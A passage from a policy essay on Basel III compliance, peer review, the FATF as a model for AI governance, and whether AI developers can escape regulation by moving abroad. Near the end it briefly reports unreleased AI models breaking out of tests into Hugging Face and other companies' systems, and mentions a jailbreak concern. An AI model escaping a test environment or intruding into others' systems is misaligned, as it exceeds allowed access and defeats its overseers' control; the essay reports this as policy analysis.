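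Competition does not explain everything, because the Commission also justified some of the changes as corrections to rules it considered faulty or needlessly costly. It acted on an American draft, without waiting to see what the United States would do, and wrote that its changes address departures that other countries had made or were "extremely likely" to make. In the two-state game, a government that expects its neighbour to be lax likewise has a reason to be lax first.

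Delay also made the standard harder to apply. Few banks have adopted the new trading models, so specialist data companies have had little reason to build the price databases that the models need. Without those databases, more risks fail the test for real prices, and banks need more capital than the Committee expected. The Commission then cited the extra capital as a reason for relief. Early adopters of an AI floor could face a similar problem if the floor required tests by outside specialists, because few firms would train them for a small market.

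Article 461a resembles the strategy in the repeated version of the game, in which each state stays strict as long as the other does. It improves on that strategy by having time limits, since one breach in the game ended cooperation for good. But it is a poor penalty because the EU responds to weaker American rules by weakening its own. Europeans therefore bear much of the harm, and any disadvantage to American banks is a side effect.

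### Britain and the other members

Britain is introducing the trading rules, known as the FRTB, in two stages. According to the Commission's regulation, the British authorities are expected to apply the standard calculation from 2027 and internal models from 2028, four and five years after the agreed date. Canada and Japan had applied the FRTB by mid-2024.

The Basel Committee (2026) published its own count for 30 September 2026. It leaves out Russia, which has not reported its progress since 2021.

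| Stage or standard | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Published all the final rules | About 75% |
| All the final rules in force | 47% |
| Output floor in force | About 85% |
| New rules for lending and operational risk in force | About 85% |
| New trading rules in force | More than 40% |

With few exceptions, members have announced that their banks must apply the rules by April 2027. The Committee expects implementation to be nearly complete in the first half of that year.

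These percentages give every member the same weight, so the United States counts as much as Argentina, although US decisions affect far more international trading. The Committee's schedule of reviews lists 19 members, counting the EU as one, so 47% is nine members. The percentages also show only whether rules are in force. The Committee grades separately how closely those rules follow the standard. The EU can therefore count as having its trading rules in force in January 2027 even if its banks need no extra capital.

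### A downward ratchet or a late rise?

The figures support the more hopeful reading for most of the package. About 85% of members have the output floor and the new lending rules, and the EU adopted them without waiting for the United States. Even in trading, the EU and the United States have mostly failed to raise requirements as far as they had agreed, rather than cutting them. The European multiplier returns a bank to its old requirement but no lower. The American proposal raises risk-weighted assets for trading, although milder stress tests more than cancel the effect on market risk itself.

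The overall American cut also starts from high capital requirements. Federal Reserve staff told the governors that requirements would probably remain at least as strict as before the pandemic. The OCC (2026), another of the three regulators, described the reduction for large banks as modest. The 16% increase proposed in 2023 never became law, so dropping it did not reduce any bank's capital.

The case for a downward ratchet rests on how changes spread. Barr counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that lower requirements, and feared that they could start "a race to the bottom on standards". The European regulation already works this way, repeatedly justifying exceptions on the ground that another jurisdiction has made one or is about to. For example, one country lets banks break up an index of loans into its parts, and the EU then allows the same. Governments have been much slower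 to copy one another's stricter rules. The United States plans to abolish internal models for lending, for instance, but the EU has kept them. If each member adopts the others' exceptions and ignores their additions, the common rule will drift toward a collection of everyone's exceptions without any member having proposed it.

American officials reply that national tailoring keeps states inside the accord. Bowman pointed out that American law bars regulators from relying on external credit ratings, which the Basel rules use to set risk weights, so the United States has to judge companies in some other way. She said she would question American membership of a Committee that demanded "blind adherence". A floor with some exceptions is worth more than a strict one that the largest financial power has left. Staff also told the governors that the proposal as a whole, even with its exceptions, would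 set higher requirements than Basel does.

This defence works better for some exceptions than for others. The bar on credit ratings explains why the United States needs its own way to identify safe companies, but not why it would treat securitisations more generously. Under Basel, banks get a favourable setting in the capital formula only for securitisations that meet standards of structure and transparency, and the American proposal would extend it to all of them. An overall comparison also means little to a foreign rival. Stricter American rules on company loans do not help a French bank that competes with an American one in derivatives.

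So far the record looks more like a late, partial rise than a downward ratchet. The accord has held best in ordinary lending and worst in trading, where business moves most easily between countries. Cañón Salazar and colleagues' model would predict that pattern, since regulators compete hardest for banks that can leave. But the trading rules are also newer and more complicated, and their faults would have caused some delay anyway.

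The United States has mainly reduced its own additions to the floor, which no agreement obliged it to keep. A better test of the ratchet will be whether the European relief lasts. The relief expires on 31 December 2029, and the Commission has already used the full three years that Article 461a allows, so an extension would need new legislation. But the Commission has said it will consider its next steps in a report on the competitiveness of European banks, because the foreign departures that prompted the relief may prove permanent.

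## Does peer review make members comply?

The Basel Committee has publicly graded members' compliance with its standards since 2012, though it cannot fine those that depart from them. Under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), officials from other countries compare a member's banking rules with the Basel text and report where they fall short. The reviews have prompted some governments to correct their rules before the reports came out. But in 2014 the EU received the lowest grade for one part of its rules, and the exemption that led to that grade was still in use in 2025.

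### How a review works

One half of the programme covers timeliness. Members report which standards they have adopted, and the Committee publishes the answers, including the implementation counts for 2026 given earlier. The other half is the peer review itself, which takes about a year. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the steps:

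1. The member compares its own rules with the Basel text and sends the results to the Committee's secretariat.
2. The secretariat chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member, and several experts. The leader and the member agree on the standards to review and on a sample of banks, which should normally hold at least 60% of the relevant assets.
3. One expert compares each part of the rules with the Basel text line by line and flags anything that is not clearly compliant. A second expert goes through the flagged items and strikes out differences in wording that have no practical effect.
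4. The team estimates how much the remaining departures matter, meets the regulators and sometimes the banks, and proposes grades.
5. The member comments on the draft. It can still improve its grades by changing its rules before a cut-off date, about three months before publication.
6. A separate group of officials checks the draft, and the full Committee approves it by consensus. The member may speak at that meeting but has no part in the decision. The Committee then publishes the report with the member's response.

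The team calculates the effect of measurable departures on banks' reported ratios. Suppose a bank has €9.5 billion of capital and reports €95 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. If the Basel text would have given €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the ratio would be 9.5%, so the national rule overstates it by half a percentage point. The team judges other departures, such as a missing rule on who oversees a bank's models, by discussion.

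| Grade | Combined effect of the departures on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the member has not adopted the standard |

Reviewers grade each part of the rules and the rules as a whole. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest grade for any part. Rules stricter than Basel count as compliant, but they cannot make up for a weakness elsewhere.

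Follow-up is the weakest stage. The team lists faults to revisit at the next review, and a member that has corrected its rules can ask for a new grade. But a member has to report back only if it changes its rules, so one that does nothing does not have to explain itself to the Committee until the next review. Members used to publish yearly progress reports, but the latest on the Basel Committee's list date from March 2019. The programme's stated purpose has also become more modest, changing from to "ensure" full, timely and consistent implementation in the 2022 edition of the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for Jurisdictional Assessments* to "promote" it in the 2025 edition.

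### What the reviewers do not check

The reviewers compare a country's written rules with the Basel text. They do not check whether banks obey those rules or how strictly supervisors apply them, and they do not grade the choices that Basel leaves to national discretion. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examine supervision in a separate programme.

This is a large omission, because much of the evidence of evasion concerns rules that looked sound on paper. The German banks that Behn and colleagues studied underestimated their borrowers' risk using models that supervisors had approved. A comparison of capital rules would also miss the uneven treatment of failing banks in Acharya's model. China received the top grade for its regulations in 2013, but the grade did not measure the quality of its banks' loans.

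The reviewers also depend on figures supplied by the member they are reviewing. In 2014 the team that assessed the EU received only summary statistics from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, and had to accept their quality "in good faith". American regulators likewise supplied the calculations for the review of their own rules.

### The EU and the United States in 2014

Most members did well in the first reviews. Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada received the top grade in 2013 and 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). In December 2014 the Committee published its reviews of the EU and the United States together. According to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, the EU was then the only member graded materially non-compliant.

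The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* reports on the EU and the United States (both 2014) are useful to compare because they covered the same standards at the same time, and each side helped to grade the other. A Canadian regulator led the EU review team, which included an American expert. The head of the Swiss regulator led the US review team, which included experts from Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the European Commission. This arrangement could encourage leniency, since each side knows that the other is helping to review it. The EU's harsh grades suggest that any leniency was limited.

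| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Parts graded compliant | 8 of 14 | 7 of 13 |
| Parts graded largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Parts graded materially non-compliant | Banks' own models for lending | Securitisation; standard calculation for market risk |
| Parts graded non-compliant | Risk that the other party to a derivative will not pay | None |

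The EU had a slightly better record on most of its rules, but its worst fault, which concerned the credit valuation adjustment (CVA), was more serious. The CVA is the amount by which a bank marks down a derivative because the other party may fail to pay. Suppose an airline owes a bank €10 million on a currency contract, and the bank marks this down by 2%. If the airline's finances worsen and the markdown rises to 5%, the bank loses €300,000, even though the airline hasn't missed a payment. Basel III requires capital against such losses. The EU exempted contracts with pension funds, many public bodies and almost all non-financial companies, partly because the European Parliament wanted to spare those companies the cost. The team found that the exemption severely inflated the capital ratios of five of the 20 banks in its sample.

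The other low European grade had two main causes. Banks that used their own models for most lending could permanently exclude government debt from those models, and much of that debt then had a risk weight of zero. The EU also multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 0.7619. This factor is 8 divided by 10.5, so it cancels the increase from the old 8% minimum to Basel III's 10.5%.

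In the United States, Congress's ban on relying on credit ratings ruled out the method Basel then used for securitisation, so regulators had written their own formula. They maintained that it required more capital on average, but the team found that it required materially less from some large banks. The second American fault was a temporary Basel concession for securitisations held for trading, which the regulators had kept after it expired.

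### Which faults did members correct?

The quickest correction came while the American review was still open. The team had found that many of Basel's conditions for using lending models were missing from American regulations and appeared only in unpublished instructions to bank examiners, if at all. On 18 November 2014, weeks before the review was published, the regulators proposed to add a number of them. The Committee extended the cut-off date to the end of the month, and the team graded this part largely compliant, writing that the grade would otherwise have been lower. The regulators completed the change in 2015. Under the current handbook, only rules that are final by the cut-off date count.

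The European team also reported that the EU had dealt with several early findings during the review. Each report lists such changes in an annex. Counting them would be a poor way to measure the programme's success, because a clarified sentence would count as much as a rise in required capital, and the total would include changes that members had already planned.

The larger faults remained. The EU replied that a new law on CVA was hard to justify while the Committee was revising the standard. American regulators gave much the same reason for waiting to address both of their low grades. Members therefore have a respectable excuse for delay when a standard is always under revision.

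The EU kept its exemption after the Committee finished revising the CVA standard in 2020. A 2016 exercise by the European Banking Authority (EBA) found that counting the exempt contracts would have tripled the median bank's CVA charge. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues follow up peer review report* (2025) says the EBA was still checking in November 2025 how national supervisors handled exempt contracts with companies outside the EU. The EBA found that they largely assessed the risk well enough, so supervision may make up for part of the gap. The EU has also kept its discount for small businesses, and in 2019 legislators extended it to larger loans.

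US regulators promised to consider changing their market risk rules quickly once the Committee had finished its own. The Committee finished in January 2019, and the American version was still incomplete in December 2026. On securitisation, the Committee was already moving toward a formula like the American one when the grade appeared, so this gap narrowed partly because the Committee changed its standard.

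The pattern suggests that peer review works best on rules that regulators can change themselves. The officials who sit on the Committee care about their reputation among colleagues, and American regulators could propose missing requirements before their review was over. But they could not repeal an Act of Congress, and European supervisors could not overrule Parliament. American market risk does not fit this pattern well, because regulators had the power to act and still took years.

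Earlier criticism also had a limited effect on European legislators. A preliminary review in October 2012 found the EU's draft rules materially non-compliant on the quality of banks' capital and the treatment of assets such as low-rated government debt, according to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*. Parliament passed the law eight months later. By 2014 the rules on the quality of capital had been upgraded to largely compliant, but those covering government debt had not.

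### The next grades

By the end of 2025 the Committee had completed about 80 assessments, covering capital, liquidity and limits on large loans to a single borrower. Reviews of the leverage ratio began to appear in October 2026, and those of the EU and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2027.

Reviews of the revised rules on risk weights, the subject of the recent disputes, come later. Hong Kong's is due at the end of 2026 and Japan's at the end of 2027. Reviews of the EU, Switzerland and the United States are not due until the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after members had agreed to start applying the rules, and China's is due at the end of 2029.

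The long wait for a grade makes it easier for exceptions to spread. The European Commission justified its relief for banks' trading by citing an American draft, when no independent body had graded either side's departures. The relief should count against the EU in 2029, because it will still be in force on 1 January 2028, the date on which reviewers will measure the effect of temporary concessions. By the time the grade appears, however, the relief will have only months left.

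Lateness carries one automatic sanction. If a member has not published all its final rules by 1 January 2028, after five years' grace, the Committee's website will list it as non-compliant until it does.

### Is the process too mechanical?

American banks have a different complaint. Carney (2025), speaking for the American Bankers Association in *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, argues that reviewers check rules item by item instead of asking how much capital a country's banks must hold. In 2014 American rules were stricter than Basel in several ways, including tougher leverage requirements and yearly stress tests, but this did not improve the country's grade. Carney wants reviewers to give credit for the overall level of capital.

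This would make sense if the only aim were a safe banking system, but the reviews also protect competition. Suppose a country requires $2 billion more capital than Basel against mortgages and $2 billion less against derivatives. Its banks as a group hold the agreed amount, but a bank that mainly trades derivatives has too little capital and an advantage over foreign rivals. The charge of box-ticking is also partly unfair, because the second expert's job is to remove trivial differences and the grades depend on measured effects.

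Carney is right, though, that a government does not get a better grade for exceeding the floor. Carney adds that the need for reform would largely disappear if regulators removed the stricter American rules, and the proposals of March 2026 would remove some of them. There is no sign that the grading system led to these proposals. But a review that ignores everything above the minimum can only defend the floor and does not help standards ratchet upward.

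Das and Byres (2024) defend the programme in *Basel Committee at 50*, which is partly an insider's account because Byres was once the Committee's Secretary General. They acknowledge that some members found the assessments mechanical and that reviewers kept finding ambiguities in the standards. In their view, the reviews matter because a member has to show other regulators and markets that it complies, and because published reports reveal departures from the standards and prompt corrections. The American change of November 2014 supports this view, but the European exemption shows how far a government can ignore such a report. They also suggest using the programme to monitor rollbacks. Reviews would have to be much faster for that, as the EU and the United States will have gone about 15 years between full examinations of their risk weights.

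### A review with consequences

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, puts more pressure on the countries it reviews. Its 40 Recommendations, which now also cover terrorist financing, have no more legal force than the Basel standards. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

The FATF's peer reviews, called mutual evaluations, produce two sets of grades. Experts from other countries first judge whether a country's laws match each Recommendation. They then visit for about two weeks and judge whether the system works, for example whether prosecutors convict money launderers and courts confiscate their profits. The FATF made this second set of grades a standard part of its reviews in 2013, and it covers much of what Basel's reviewers leave out.

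A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF can put it on the grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The government commits to a plan with deadlines, and the country stays on the list until inspectors have visited and confirmed the reforms. The FATF also keeps a blacklist, which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and asks other countries to take active measures against those on it.

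The grey list imposes no formal penalty, but it puts pressure on countries because banks and investors may demand more paperwork from customers there or stop dealing with them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The estimate allows for many other economic conditions, but listed countries often have political or financial troubles that also deter investors, so the true effect may be smaller.

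The threat seems to change laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing prompted governments to change their policies, and the effect depended on how closely a country was tied to international markets. By the FATF's own count, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

Critics object that governments pass laws to get off the FATF's list and then barely use them. The FATF's results give this some support, because countries have scored much worse on whether their systems work than on their laws. Because the FATF grades the two separately, its reviews can at least show this gap, which a Basel review cannot.

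The other objection is that the pressure falls mostly on weak states. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2021, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. The FATF has listed some richer or larger economies, including Iceland, Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 it also changed its criteria to focus on countries with bigger financial sectors and give the poorest ones more time. But none of the countries it has listed could hurt the world's banks as much as the United States could by shutting them out of the dollar.

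### The FATF as a model for AI

*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) proposes the FATF as the model for governing AI. Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group, considers nuclear arms control the wrong comparison because governments ran nuclear programmes at identifiable sites, while private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Wagman considers banking a closer comparison because banks compete across borders and no single bank can contain the danger.

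Under the proposal, countries would first agree on broad norms, then turn them into criteria for real-world results rather than technical procedures, which would be out of date within months. Independent panels would judge states and companies. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, while the rest would face rising costs.

The criteria for results are the most useful part of this for an AI floor, because so many existing AI rules prescribe only a procedure. Wagman is also right that a standard can spread without a treaty, and cites the FATF's cryptocurrency rules, which more than 120 countries have adopted. But adopting rules is easier than enforcing them, and the article offers no evidence on how well those countries enforce them.

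A greater difficulty is that this kind of pressure would do little to the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are. The grey list hurts listed countries because they need foreign banks more than the banks need them. Most countries similarly depend on advanced AI models and chips from abroad, so the threat of losing access could push many governments to adopt a floor. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the United States and China is essential, and hopes that a wider coalition such as the G20 could then keep up the pressure.

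In banking, publicity alone persuaded American regulators to fill gaps in their rules, but it did not persuade the European Parliament to give up an exemption that Parliament wanted. The FATF's penalties have changed laws in many countries, though mostly in those that could not afford to lose foreign capital. Neither kind of review has reliably made the largest economies comply with a rule their own politicians opposed, and an AI floor would depend most on those economies.

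## Can AI developers escape a floor by moving?

Banks from strictly regulated countries tend to expand where rules are lighter, and AI developers might do the same. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warned in March 2026 that a developer facing burdensome safety audits in one country might move its work to another. A leading American developer would find this difficult because the US government could probably block the move. But a developer can avoid many rules without moving, by restricting a model to its own staff or by arguing that an exemption applies.

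### What a developer would have to move

An AI company has several parts that it could move separately, and a government can attach rules to any of them.

| Part of the business | What holds it in place | What a developer could gain by moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The home government's power over money, chips and models | Escape from rules on locally registered companies |
| Staff | The chips and models they work with | Little, unless the rest follows |
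| Training sites | The supply of chips, and export licences for them | Escape from rules on training in that country |
| Release market | Revenue from customers there | Escape from that market's rules, at the cost of its customers |
| Internal deployment | Very little | Escape from rules that cover only released products |

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the American AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of the obstacles. Chips are the hardest thing to move. Under American rules, shipping a controlled chip abroad is an export even if its owner stays the same, so the president could block the shipment. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a leading developer would need to move millions. If it left them behind, it would have to buy replacements from chipmakers that depend on American equipment and software, and the US government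 could press those firms not to sell.

The president could also use an emergency powers law to freeze the company's money and block its transactions with foreigners. Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would then avoid the company. Its staff could leave as individuals, but Redwood Research doubts that they would remember enough to compete with the developers that stayed. They would also need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and the government could block them from transferring those too.

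This argument depends on political will as well as legal power. Redwood Research expects a president to act because both parties treat AI leadership as a matter of national security. That seems right for a sudden departure, but a developer that built each new data centre abroad over ten years would provoke less alarm, although Redwood Research expects a backlash against that too. The legal power may also have gaps. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the emergency law does not allow controls on "informational materials", which arguably include AI models. That exception would not help a company move its chips.

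### Rules that follow the product

Suppose one country requires tests for every model trained on its territory, and another requires them for every model sold on its territory. A developer can escape the first country's rule by training abroad and still serve customers there over the internet. It can escape the second country's rule only by giving up its customers in that country.

The EU's AI Act mostly takes the second approach, so an American developer that sells in Europe gains nothing under the Act by moving to Singapore. Stan reports that the Commission can fine such a company merely for refusing to supply information.

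However, the strength of a rule tied to a market depends on how much developers need that market. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce digital rules on foreign companies. Most countries can more easily regulate the local firms that adapt foreign models for hospitals, banks or shops, because local courts can reach those firms' staff and assets. A rule tied to a developer's location is easier to escape by moving, but the government that imposes it can inspect the developer's premises and regulate models that the developer never sells.

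### A game between states and developers

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. Within one country it has four steps:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, each company complies or looks for a way round the rules.
3. If a company evades them, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
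4. The company then decides whether to stay or leave the market.

The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with partial evasion that the government tolerates, or with withdrawal. An invented example shows what decides between them. A developer earns $500 million in a country, where the required tests would cost it $100 million. Evading the rule costs $20 million in legal and technical work. If the government responds, the developer has to pay for the tests after all, plus a fine of $150 million. With a probability p that the government responds, evasion costs an average of

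$20 million + p × $250 million

This is less than the $100 million cost of compliance if p is below 32%. The developer stays in either case, because it keeps about half its earnings even after a fine. In a country where it earns only $50 million, the same tests would make it withdraw. But if ten such countries accepted the same tests, their combined market would again be worth $500 million, and the developer would have good reason to comply. Small countries therefore have more to gain from a common floor than large ones do.

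The global version of the game adds competition between governments for investment, and lobbying by companies that play one government off against another. It also has four outcomes, and the last column of the table applies each to a state that has chosen not to regulate.

| Outcome | What happens | Position of a state with few rules |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Each state keeps its own rules and tolerates some evasion | May attract business, but its citizens have less protection |
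| Harmonisation | States align their rules by treaty, mutual recognition or joint rulemaking | Has to join or remain outside |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies apply one large market's rules everywhere | Gets the safer product without enforcing anything |
| Fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon some markets | Gets whatever version companies choose to sell there |

When one state imposes strict rules unilaterally, a state with few rules shares the gains, as the lax state did in the two-state game. The lax state has little reason to write its own rules as long as companies follow the stricter ones. The gains end if the strict state relaxes its rules.

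*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that governments will have to trade off arbitrage against fragmentation, because rules that differ enough to suit each country also create gaps to exploit. Lancieri and colleagues expect a fragmented world in which governments cooperate only where it clearly benefits them. They see President Trump's January 2025 order, which revoked earlier safety measures, as an invitation for companies to move to the United States. Most of the leading developers are already there, so they may not need to move to get lighter rules.

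### Staying put and avoiding the rules

Banks did most of their arbitrage without going abroad, and AI companies have similar options. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways a company could obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. The paper calls these tactics "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, and sorts them into three groups.

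A company may first try to stay outside the Act's scope. For example, it could run its model abroad, have a person there use the output to make a decision about a European customer, and then argue that nobody in the EU had used an AI system's output. The Act's preamble is meant to prevent this by covering output intended for use in the EU, but a company could still argue that the person, not the model, made the decision.

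Other strategies rely on exemptions, since the Act excludes some scientific research and regulates open-source projects more lightly. Yew and colleagues compare this tactic to Japan killing about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from whaling limits. A company can also aim for a less demanding category. An AI tool designed for schools may count as high-risk, so its maker could present it as a general-purpose model that is useful to teachers.

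Location plays only a small part in this taxonomy. Moving training abroad might weaken the Act's copyright duties, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training elsewhere. But using servers elsewhere is not a reliable defence. When Google was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, the company argued that the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state.

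The taxonomy describes what companies could do. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new, and relied largely on analogies from other fields. The size of the incentive to avoid it is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and another that it can add up to 17% to development costs, which would be up to €170 million for a €1 billion project. A cost of €400,000 would matter little to a leading developer, but it might reorganise its business to save €170 million.

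### Withheld products and threats to leave

According to Lancieri and colleagues, Meta and Apple have postponed or skipped European launches of their newest AI models, citing legal uncertainty. These delays show that companies will forgo some European revenue, but they are weak evidence of how companies respond to safety rules. In 2024, Apple blamed an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act, for delaying its AI features, which it released in the EU the following spring.

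In May 2026, European Commission officials planned to ask Anthropic to make its Mythos model available in the EU, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to a model, but The Decoder reported that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed governments, so Anthropic's caution was probably not a response to the AI Act. Even so, a developer with a model that governments want has some bargaining power over them.

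A developer's absence from a market also protects citizens there less than it would with most products, because a model running on a server in another country can still attack computers in that market.

Threats to leave have been more common than departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but days later he said it had no plans to leave. Redwood Research thinks such threats have little credibility with the American government, which could block the move. They are more credible to a government that controls only access to its own market, because a company can stop selling there without permission. Google, for example, gave up its search service in mainland China rather than continue to censor results.

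### Manus and the Gulf

Manus makes AI agents, programs that independently carry out tasks such as market research and coding. It started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation and later ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds, even though Meta was American and Manus had its headquarters in Singapore.

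The companies obeyed. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems in June 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Manus as saying it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". By September the founders were back in control, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that ownership was still unsettled and that the Chinese company Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

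Singapore did not object when China blocked Meta's deal with Manus. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that a technology company's home government decides whether it may relocate to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Developers cannot rely on a host country to shield them from China or the United States if it wants good relations with both.

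The Manus case shows that a company's former home country can still control its most important transactions after its headquarters have moved. It is limited evidence about a safety floor, because China objected to an American company's purchase of Manus, not to the quality of Manus's risk assessments, and China's order did not force Manus to return from Singapore.

Data centres in the Gulf let developers move more gradually. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a large computing site in Abu Dhabi, and Redwood Research mentions Saudi Arabia as another country that may build more. Exporting advanced American chips there requires a licence, so the United States keeps some control over what developers can build there. The Biden administration went further, with a rule that companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the government has since rescinded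 it.

Training a model at a Gulf site would currently do little to help a developer avoid safety duties, because selling the model in Europe brings the same duties wherever it was trained. Moving there would help more if a floor applied only to training within participating countries.

### How far a home government can reach

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

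The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

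This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the order's legal basis is doubtful. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated similar cloud services as exempt. Harvard Law Review's essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain", and a company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

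These doubts matter less for a developer that wants to leave. Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit model weights most clearly, because the weights are the technology itself. Even if a court ruled that answering a foreigner's question is not an export, sending the whole model to a data centre abroad would still look like one. The order is therefore good evidence that the United States could stop its developers from leaving, although the courts may not let it control every foreign user's access.

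The order had an effect beyond Anthropic. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model broadly in July, after the government agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now need the government's permission in practice, although Trump's order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement.

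The government has not published the framework it uses for these decisions, so another country could not copy it or check whether the United States was applying it consistently. The June order also shows a drawback of keeping models secret from foreigners. Lawfare reports that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. An order that locks many of them out of their own model could delay the repair of the fault that prompted it.

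### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can benefit from a model long before selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly, and developers increasingly use unreleased models to help build newer models. Whether the EU AI Act covers such internal use depends on two exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research.

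Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment and concludes that the question is open. One argument for applying it is that a developer that gives its staff a model for everyday work has arguably put it into service, which would end the exemption for testing. The scientific exemption might not apply either, because research that aims to produce a better commercial model is not purely scientific.

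However, "putting into service" fits complete AI systems better than the models inside them, and the Act's heaviest duties at issue here fall on models. Lawyers who argue that the Act covers internal models have to treat them as parts of a system or read "placing on the market" broadly. The line between scientific and commercial research is also unclear, since a discovery in basic research may end up in the next product.

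The dispute became urgent after OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered three companies' systems during tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

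The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that a model that escapes a closed test should not fall into a "regulatory black hole". This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but it means the Act applies only after the escape. A floor on risk assessment should apply earlier, when a developer can still decide not to run the test.

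Location matters much more for internal models than for released ones. Pistillo's main arguments for covering internal systems all depend on a connection to the EU, such as staff who use the system there or output that reaches Europe. Most of them might not apply to a developer that kept a model within its American offices. California's SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. An international floor would similarly need the home government's rules to cover models that are never released.

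### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can run a copy. The EU AI Act waives some duties for these open-weight models, but not if they pose systemic risk. The developer of a very capable open model therefore has the same duties before release as the developer of a comparable closed one.

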